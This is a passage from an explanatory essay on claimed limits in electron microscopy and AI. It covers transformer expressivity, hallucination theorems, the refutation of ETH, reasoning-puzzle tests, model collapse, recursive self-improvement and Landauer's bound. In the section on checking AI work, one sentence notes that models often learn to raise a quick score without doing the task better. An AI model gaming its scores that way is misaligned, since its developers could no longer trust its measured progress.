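Ptychography, which recovers the phase by computation, gives the sharpest electron images of hard materials, where the lens was the main obstacle and electrons were plentiful. It is less suited to proteins, because radiation damage limits how many electrons can be used. *Zernike-efficient phase contrast with a scanned electron probe* (Pelz, 2026) explains that the usual scanned-beam version captures at most half the phase information per electron that an ideal phase plate does, so it needs at least twice the dose for the same precision.

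Experiments are further behind. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Electron Fourier ptychography for phase reconstruction*, reached 6.3 ångströms on frozen protein crystals with only 4.5 electrons per square ångström. They tilted a broad beam instead of scanning a narrow one, which requires no new hardware. Pelz proposes adding a phase plate to a scanned-beam microscope. In simulations, this recovers nearly all the missing information. If the plate is a laser, the design needs additional lenses that nobody has yet demonstrated.

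Reducing the damage itself has proved harder. Cooling the sample with liquid helium to about 13 degrees above absolute zero, instead of 80 with liquid nitrogen, slows the growth of disorder by a factor of 1.5. Some researchers have suggested sending the electrons in pulses, but Patwardhan and colleagues see no reason to expect this to help, because even electrons that arrive close together in time usually hit places tens of thousands of ångströms apart.

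### One molecule, and one cell

The limit still rules out an atomic-detail image of a single, unique molecule. As damage builds up, each new electron provides less information, in proportion to the square of the detail that remains. For 3-ångström detail, this falls as e^(−*D*/3.6), where *D* is the dose so far in electrons per square ångström. Even an endless exposure would therefore provide only as much information as 3.6 electrons per square ångström that did no damage. In a one-ångström pixel, that is 3.6 ± 1.9 electrons, from which the microscope would have to detect a contrast of a few percent. Helium cooling would raise 3.6 to about 5.4. A perfect lens, detector or phase plate would only make full use of those electrons.

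This limit is closer to fundamental than Abbe's or Scherzer's, because it depends on how electrons interact with light atoms, which no designer can change. Averaging avoids it only for structures that occur in many copies. Mapping a protein that takes many shapes requires enough images of each shape, and the protein's flexible parts blur or vanish from the map.

Cryo-electron tomography is a partial exception. Biologists freeze a cell, cut a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through, and tilt it to photograph the same region from many angles. A computer combines the pictures into a three-dimensional image of that single piece of the cell. This works because coarse detail survives much longer than fine detail. After a total of 100 electrons per square ångström, 30-ångström detail keeps 87 percent of its strength, while 3-ångström detail keeps about a millionth. The image can therefore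 show membranes, filaments and large protein complexes where they sat in the living cell, but not their atoms.

If the region contains many copies of one molecule, such as the ribosome, the computer can cut out their images and average them. Better software has made these averages sharp enough for biologists to fit atomic models, according to *Evaluating the Volta phase plate for improved tomogram alignment in cryo-electron tomography*. They can then place the averaged structure back at each copy's position in the cell, which shows how the ribosomes are arranged but gives every copy the same atomic structure. A molecule that occurs only once in the slice remains a coarse shape.

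## Mathematical limits claimed for AI models

The limits researchers have claimed for AI models include theorems, an unproved conjecture and a test result. Abbe's derivation still holds, although his prediction turned out to be wrong. Similarly, the mathematics behind some of these claims still holds, but it matters less because people now use the models differently.

### Answering in one pass

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all large models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. This suits hardware that does many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers fixes how many steps can run in sequence, however long the text is.

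Some tasks seem to need more steps for longer inputs. Suppose five cups stand in a row, someone swaps two of them at a time, and the model must output the first cup's position after *n* swaps. Following the swaps one by one takes *n* steps. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains, takes about log *n* rounds. Nobody knows how to do this in a fixed number of rounds without an enormous amount of parallel work.

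Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a certain kind of shallow circuit can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. As the input length *n* increases, the number of gates grows only as a power of *n*, and the longest chain of gates stays the same length. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

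The proof assumes that the model stores each number with about log *n* bits and answers as soon as it has read the input. It rules out only exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a model may still track ten swaps. The conclusion that transformers fail at the cup task also depends on the task lying outside TC⁰, which is a standard but unproved assumption.

The best argument for taking the limit seriously is that the weakness comes from the same parallelism that makes it possible to train huge models. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any equally parallel design would share this weakness, in which case making models bigger wouldn't help. The assumption about precision also matters little, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proved the bound for numbers stored far more precisely than any real model stores them.

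The assumption that the model answers at once was much easier to drop. The 2022 proof didn't cover models that read their own earlier output, as its authors pointed out. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To track the cups, it can write down their new arrangement after each swap, so each pass through the layers has to handle only one swap. PALM got past Abbe's limit in a similar way, by combining many exposures to show detail that one exposure couldn't.

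In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) calculated how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. A transformer that writes *t* steps can carry out *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine can imitate that transformer in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input. The table leaves out constant factors, and the gains in its last three rows assume a slightly modified transformer with idealized attention.

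| Written steps | For 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log *n* | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| *n* | 1,000 | The cup task, and anything else a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any power of *n* | | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of *n* |

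Each written step takes a full pass through the model, so the next limit is how many steps someone is willing to run. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that no fixed formula for the number of steps is enough for every problem. If the number of steps *r* grows at least as fast as the length of the input, then *r*^1.01 steps can solve some problems that *r* steps can't.

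Earlier results implied that *r*⁹ steps can do more than *r*. Le and colleagues narrowed the gap by proving that even *r*^1.01 steps can do more than *r*. They started by supposing the opposite. Padding an input with meaningless symbols makes it longer and so allows more steps, which would mean that *r*^1.02 steps could do no more than *r*^1.01, and so on up to *r*⁹. That contradicts the earlier result. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture, but ordinary computers have the same kind of hierarchy, so it doesn't reveal a weakness specific to language models.

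Theorems about what a transformer could compute don't always predict what it learns. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of one-pass transformers with experiments on small transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy, a result that favours the people who claim limits.

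But some predictions that a task would be hard for transformers failed because of an unrealistic premise. Several theories assume that each unit of attention draws on a single token, which would make it hard to tell whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. Real attention averages over many tokens, and small transformers learned this task. They couldn't learn to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, including in their training examples, although that problem is in TC⁰. In that case the obstacle was training, which most of the theories leave out.

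### Unavoidable errors

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model used as a general problem solver must sometimes give false answers. They define the truth as a function that gives the correct answer to every prompt, and a hallucination as any output that differs from that answer.

The proof relies on a diagonal argument, the method Turing used for the halting problem. It starts with a list of models that a computer can generate and a list of all possible prompts. The correct answer to the first prompt is defined as something other than what the first model gives, the correct answer to the second as something other than what the second model gives, and so on. A computer can work out all these answers by running the models, yet every model on the list gets at least one wrong. Better training or a different architecture only produces another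 model for the list. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), this also means a model can't remove all its own hallucinations by reasoning in writing.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to every computer program and not only to language models. Its proof also defines the truth as a function constructed to make the models wrong, and nothing suggests that facts about capital cities or drug doses behave like that. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that the theorem doesn't show how often errors occur. A model could be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still be reliable if users almost never sent them, for example because each was longer than a million words. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) replies that this kind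 of reassurance holds only if future questions resemble the training data, which they may not.

A statistical argument explains everyday errors better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual training objectives lead to errors even if the training data contain none. People's birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The argument doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting the next word.

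Yet Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can decline to answer. A program that looked up known answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood. They blame much of the problem on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and the model would do better to decline.

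Letting a model say "I don't know" gets around the theorem by changing what counts as a wrong answer, since Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as wrong whenever a correct answer exists. A model that declined every question would never be wrong, but it would be useless. A useful model has to judge how likely it is to be right, and that judgment can also be wrong. No program can answer every question correctly, but how many falsehoods a model states depends on how it is trained and how readily it declines to answer.

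Some of the theory also uses "truth" in an odd sense. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if that statement is a correct proof of a new theorem.

### A hardness conjecture that failed

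Other limits apply to problems rather than models. In the 3-SAT problem, each of *n* variables can be true or false, and each condition in a list involves three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that any method for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Each added variable would multiply the work by a constant factor. A stronger version, SETH, concerns similar problems with longer conditions. Computer scientists have derived hundreds of hardness results from the two conjectures.

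Some of these results concerned AI. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) proves that, if SETH is true, no method can be much faster in an important case unless the numbers involved are small. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) uses SETH to argue that no faster model, whatever its design, can solve certain document-comparison problems.

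In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted ETH, and SETH with it. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as about

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where O allows for a constant factor. The factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's algorithm, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and both companies had the result checked by computer. Within about a month there was also an elementary proof, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes as simpler.

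As with the belief that factoring is hard, the evidence for these conjectures was a long record of failed attempts to disprove them. Bill Gasarch, who writes the same blog with Fortnow, made this point about two other conjectures in a two-year-old draft published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One is about finding three numbers that add up to zero, and the other is about finding all the shortest routes in a network. Gasarch wrote that the failed attempts were "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting, and he believed both conjectures anyway. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) has since refuted both, though the improvement is tiny. For *n* numbers, the time falls from about *n*² to *n*^1.9992.

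The new 3-SAT algorithms have no practical use either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large an input must be before an improved version of Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones. For counting the solutions of lists with as many conditions as variables, the list must have about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the list must be far longer. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) finds that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

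Most of the hardness results need only small repairs. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a weaker conjecture from 1990, which holds that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it. ETH implied that finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network exactly once takes about 2^(*n*^0.5) steps in the worst case. The older conjecture still implies that it takes more than 2^(*n*^0.49).

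The limit on attention also survived. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) explains that the proofs never needed all of SETH. They assume only that no method of searching two large sets of yes-or-no lists for a pair with no "yes" in the same place is much faster than comparing nearly every pair. That assumption has been neither proved nor disproved, but the evidence for it is the same kind as the evidence for the conjectures that failed.

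P versus NP is a much broader question. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P contains those it can solve quickly, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input length. Most experts believe that P is smaller than NP, and they have better reason to believe this than to believe ETH, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The October algorithm is far too slow to be such a method, and Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

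In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't find by itself. But Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in and checking the details of a research paper's proofs. Less than five years later, AI was finding the proofs. Even if P does not equal NP, the practical effect may be modest, because programs already solve many large 3-SAT problems from industry. Fortnow can think of few real tasks, apart from breaking codes, that still require P to equal NP.

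Turing's result on the halting problem differs from both because it is a theorem. Suppose a program could always tell whether any given program will stop. Someone could then write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The first program would be wrong about the second. No future discovery can overturn this theorem the way the October algorithms overturned ETH, and it limits every AI system that runs on a computer.

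Theorists would like to prove limits on solving problems like 3-SAT as securely as Turing proved his limits on computation. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) says that such proofs are far beyond current techniques for computers in general. They are possible for restricted machines, such as circuits of fixed depth.

### A measured ceiling

In June 2025 researchers at Apple claimed a limit based on experiments. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of similar models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, in which one model wrote out long reasoning before answering and the other did not. The models had to list every move in a puzzle's solution, and the researchers made the puzzles harder by adding pieces. They gave the models 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

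One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones.

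Running out of space doesn't fully explain the collapse. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. One model that almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers concluded that reasoning models run into the same basic limits as ordinary ones, only later.

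*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote, objects that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. When the critics asked for a short program that would print the solution to a 15-disk tower, the models usually succeeded. The paper also points out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that models scored zero for not solving them, which is a plain error in the test's design.

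The complaint about output length is only partly right. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks would take some 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit, but ten disks would take only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. A more likely explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, it completes all 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle about 73 percent of the time, but all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle only about 0.003 percent of the time. A small, constant error rate can therefore produce a sudden collapse. Such an error rate is still a weakness in a system that has to carry out long procedures without help.

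In November 2025 a group led by Cognizant's AI laboratory exceeded the limit by dropping the assumption that one model must write the whole solution in one go. The group split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and chose each move by a vote among the answers from several calls to a small language model. This completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The group gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle. The method also needs at least one call per move, so the number of calls still roughly doubles with each added disk.

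Newer models have also done far harder reasoning than any of these puzzles requires, including refuting ETH. A model that can find such a proof might still make a mistake in a list of 1,023 moves, but the 2025 models' failures on long lists were a poor guide to what later models could work out.

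## Limits claimed for AI that improves AI

Limits on what one model can compute don't determine how good its successors can become. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Sceptics have given several reasons why it should stall: models will run out of text to learn from, they will get worse if they learn from each other's output, and no system can learn anything new about the world from itself. Others cite shortages of computing power, experiments and energy.

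### How AI works on its successors

At present, a model improves AI mainly by doing work for the people who build the next one. It writes code, helps design and run experiments, and produces training examples. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found algorithms that cut language models' training time by 1 percent. AI agents also control part of the computing power that Google DeepMind uses to develop its next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

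By September 2026, AI was making 91.3 percent of the code changes at Google DeepMind, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 percent of the finished changes submitted for merging counted as fully autonomous, a category that allowed up to two rounds of human instructions.

Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could cover almost every technology in history. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated the process, which AI has not done. Cunningham and colleagues more usefully ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the laboratories got no more researchers or computers.

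### Running out of text

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, and developers have used more text for each generation. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In 2024 they revised this, expecting training sets to match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than is most efficient for the models' size. They changed the forecast partly because filtered web pages had proved about as useful as edited sources, and because developers could usefully train a model on the same text several times.

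If demand for text grows exponentially, a larger stock doesn't last much longer. If training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, finding ten times as much text delays the shortage by only two and a half years. The forecast extrapolates a trend, but unlike many such forecasts, it has clear premises: the text is public, people wrote it, and developers keep using it in the same way.

Developers have mostly dropped the second premise. A model can produce synthetic data by rephrasing existing documents or inventing exercises. It can also practise on tasks with checkable answers. The developer gives it a mathematics problem, the model makes many attempts, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's R1, one of the reasoning models in Apple's puzzle tests, learned largely this way. The method needs problems and a checker, but nobody has to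 write out the solutions.

The forecast may still be right about the text, but it is weaker evidence of when models will stop improving. Google's Gemini models, for example, were still getting better in late 2026, within the forecast period. Villalobos and colleagues never claimed that progress would stop, and they suggested continuing it through synthetic data, learning from fields with more data, and more efficient use of data.

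### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training on synthetic data could ruin a model. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a data set of the same size. They trained the next model on that text and repeated the process for several generations. They measured the damage using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts real text. When they discarded the original articles after the first round, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

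Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in every thousand words and each training set contains 1,000 words, the word has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a given set. If each model copies the word frequencies in its training set, no later model will use the word once it is absent.

The same happens to a bell curve. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that if each new curve is fitted to samples from the last one, the spread shrinks to zero. The usual estimate of the variance from *n* samples is, on average, 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls to 37 percent of the original after 100 generations and to less than 1 percent after 500. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) confirms that biased estimates speed up collapse. Removing the bias slows the decline but doesn't stop it,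 because each generation's random errors carry over to the next.

Shumailov's main experiment assumed that each generation's data replace the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They kept the real data and all earlier synthetic data, and added each new batch to the pile. For linear regression, a simple kind of statistical model, they could calculate the result exactly enough to compare the two cases. If the first model's error is *E*, replacing the data gives an error of *nE* after *n* generations. Accumulating the data gives at most

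*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *E*. The *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the data, so it shifts the fit by 1/*n* as much, and the squared error by 1/*n*². After 100 generations the error is 100 times *E* in the first case and at most 1.64 times *E* in the second. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

Other researchers soon disputed that accumulation solves the problem. Some argue that it only delays collapse and that each generation needs fresh real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites results in which a model trained on the accumulated data did worse than one trained on the real data alone. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

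Much of this dispute is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, so the 64 percent rise their bound allows doesn't count. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses a stricter definition, "total collapse", in which a model loses all its variety. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues count it as collapse when larger training sets stop improving the model, which can happen with very little synthetic data. If 1 percent of the data are off by a fixed amount, the average is off by a hundredth of that amount however much data the developer collects, just as collecting more photons doesn't correct the error in a tilted dye's measured position.

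Models degrade if they train only on their predecessors' output, but few developers would do that, since they still have their old data. The theorems about this degradation also mostly concern unfiltered samples, whereas a developer can discard bad samples before training.

### Can a system learn from its own output?

A more general argument comes from information theory. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model's output *M* depends on the world *W* only through its training data *D*, then

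I(*W*; *M*) ≤ I(*W*; *D*).

This is the data-processing inequality, a theorem that holds for every kind of model. Suppose a model has data from 100 flips of a bent coin, 60 of them heads. The coin's true chance of heads is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. The model can simulate a million more flips at 60 percent, and a statistician who mistook them for real ones would put the uncertainty at 0.05 points. But the simulated flips add no information about the coin. For the same reason, no program can recover detail from a blurred image unless the photons or the program's prior knowledge contain that detail.

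*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses the inequality to argue that a model can't improve just by learning to reproduce its own output. Its author accepts that a system can improve if it has an independent way to find out that it is wrong. An experiment provides one, because its result comes from the world, not from the model. So does a user who reports that a program crashed or that an answer missed the point. In both cases the inequality no longer applies, because it assumes that the model's output depends on the world only through the old data.

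A proof checker is different because it takes in no data from the world. The truth of a theorem follows from the axioms, just as the number 8,051 determines its factors, 83 and 97. Finding the factors adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it does take computation, which the inequality doesn't measure. A model can therefore gain a great deal from a checker without learning anything about the world. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one proof, which the checker can identify. Training on that proof makes the next model more likely to succeed on its first attempt.

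The checker has to be very reliable, though. The table is for a case where one attempt in 1,000 is right and the checker accepts every right answer.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |

A checker that is 99 percent accurate would let many errors into the training set. Software that checks formal proofs is far more accurate than that, but a language model that grades essays or research plans probably isn't. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) calls the build-up of bias from such errors an unsolved problem, and says that self-improvement depends on checking being both reliable and much easier than producing an answer. Letting the checker learn too may not help. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended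 Tasks* (2026) warns that a checker that changes during the process can reinforce its own errors. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) says that the gains from practising one task have so far carried over only to similar tasks.

### Compute, experiments and checking

Even a system that can learn from checks has to wait for their results. If writing code takes 40 percent of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 64 percent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.6. Even if writing the code took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.7. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Huxiu applies it to AI research, where training a large model takes months and building a data centre takes years.

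Experiments are probably the hardest part to speed up. A researcher with a new training method has to test it by training models, and some methods that help small models don't help large ones. Researchers with good judgment can learn more from the same computing power. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a trustworthy answer, the computing power for one full training run is enough for 1,000 tests. An AI that chose better experiments, or predicted more from small ones, would ease the shortage of computing power without new chips, though nobody knows by how much.

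Checking an AI's work is slow when the task has no clear right answer. A program can confirm that code runs faster, but judging whether a research direction is promising may take months. A developer can replace that judgment with a quick score, but models often learn to raise the score without doing the task better.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind has published some of the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its October 2026 safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more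 investment.

On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the interview, adds that he connected self-improvement with faster releases as well as better models, and said that human oversight would not disappear entirely.

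The two statements can both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more research effort to keep progress steady, and AI could supply much of that effort without any acceleration. Releasing models more often also doesn't mean capabilities are rising faster. Alternatively, the situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, when the company released more models. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, while the reports of the interview give no figure for the effect. A company has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in a newspaper, so an updated measurement would be more informative than either statement.

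### When would progress feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues turn the question into a testable condition. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Progress in *A* affects further progress by changing how hard the next improvement is to find and by making AI more capable, which helps with the research.

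Economists measure such effects with elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Let *a* be the direct effect of *A* on the amount of new progress, *b* the effect of *A* on AI capabilities, and *c* the effect of capabilities on new progress. With people and computers held fixed, growth accelerates if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Suppose that *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1 (invented figures). The total is 0.8, so the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, *c* is 2, the total is 1.3, and the growth rate rises with *A*. Good left this threshold out of his argument. Even when machines design better machines, progress can still slow if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough.

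Cunningham and colleagues estimated where AI stands using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been around 9 percent, though it has been rising. The estimate is rough, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much faster they work with AI, which they could easily misjudge. A shortage of computing power or data could also weaken the feedback loop later.

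Whitfill and Wu tried to test whether computing power is such a bottleneck, using data on wages, staff and the price of computing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If laboratories use much more computing per researcher when it gets cheaper, computing and researchers are probably substitutes, and a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the first version of their model, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing led to 2.58 percent more computing per researcher, which would mean that the two are strong substitutes.

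The second version counts only experiments close to the size of the largest models, so each experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. The figure came out at about zero, meaning extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't help in this version, because they cut the cost of training the largest models and running the experiments by the same proportion, and laboratories can use the savings to build larger models.

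The same data gave opposite answers, so the question remains open. There were also only 27 observations. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second result, since it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

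Those who think an intelligence explosion is possible acknowledge these bottlenecks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that automating both software and chip research fast enough could overcome the bottleneck from tasks that are hard to automate. It agrees that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but says that newer systems are probably approaching it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes running more AI researchers on the same chips from giving them abilities that only humans had. In its model, growth slows unless both kinds of progress continue. A million copies of an AI that can't do a necessary task would still have to wait for a human to do it. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so it may be too optimistic.

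*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that if AI were improving itself, each gain should need less human effort and computing power, yet between 2020 and 2025 the leading laboratories increased their spending at least as fast as capabilities grew. This is good evidence that progress in those years depended on growing inputs, but weaker evidence about the future, because AI did little of the research for most of that period. Companies also tend to spend more on research when it becomes more productive, so higher spending alone doesn't show that the returns are falling.

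### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Physics sets a limit on computing itself. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Before erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has gone from two possible states to one. That lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat:

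*E* = *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature (*T* = 300 kelvin), this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The table compares it with energy figures from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), which deals with CMOS, the standard chip technology. A femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Operation | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's bound for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a bit in memory | 10 femtojoules | 3.5 million |
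| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 femtojoules | 50 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 femtojoules | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from memory | 5,000 femtojoules | 1.7 billion |

An arithmetic operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller than the one in the table. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, today's chips use about 50,000 times the minimum energy. Chips will probably reach another limit first, because wires and transistors also lose energy in ways unrelated to erasing bits. According to the same analysis, standard chips could become at most about 200 times as efficient as those in 2023.

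Landauer's bound also rests on a premise that engineers can give up, which is that the computation discards information. An ordinary AND gate does this when it outputs 0, because the output doesn't show which of the inputs were 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing, with circuits that recover their energy, as the only way around the bound. Such circuits have to switch slowly to waste little energy, and programs for them need extra memory to hold what an ordinary computer would discard.

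Landauer's bound limits how many bits a computer can erase with a given amount of energy, but it doesn't limit what a model can do with those bits. The 700-fold saving on GPT-2 came entirely from better algorithms, and would have been the same on chips that already ran at Landauer's minimum.

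## How the cases compare, and the bias in choosing them

The table compares the limits from microscopy and AI. "Conditional" is short for assumption-conditional. The years run from the claim to the first successful escape, or to 2026 if there has been none.

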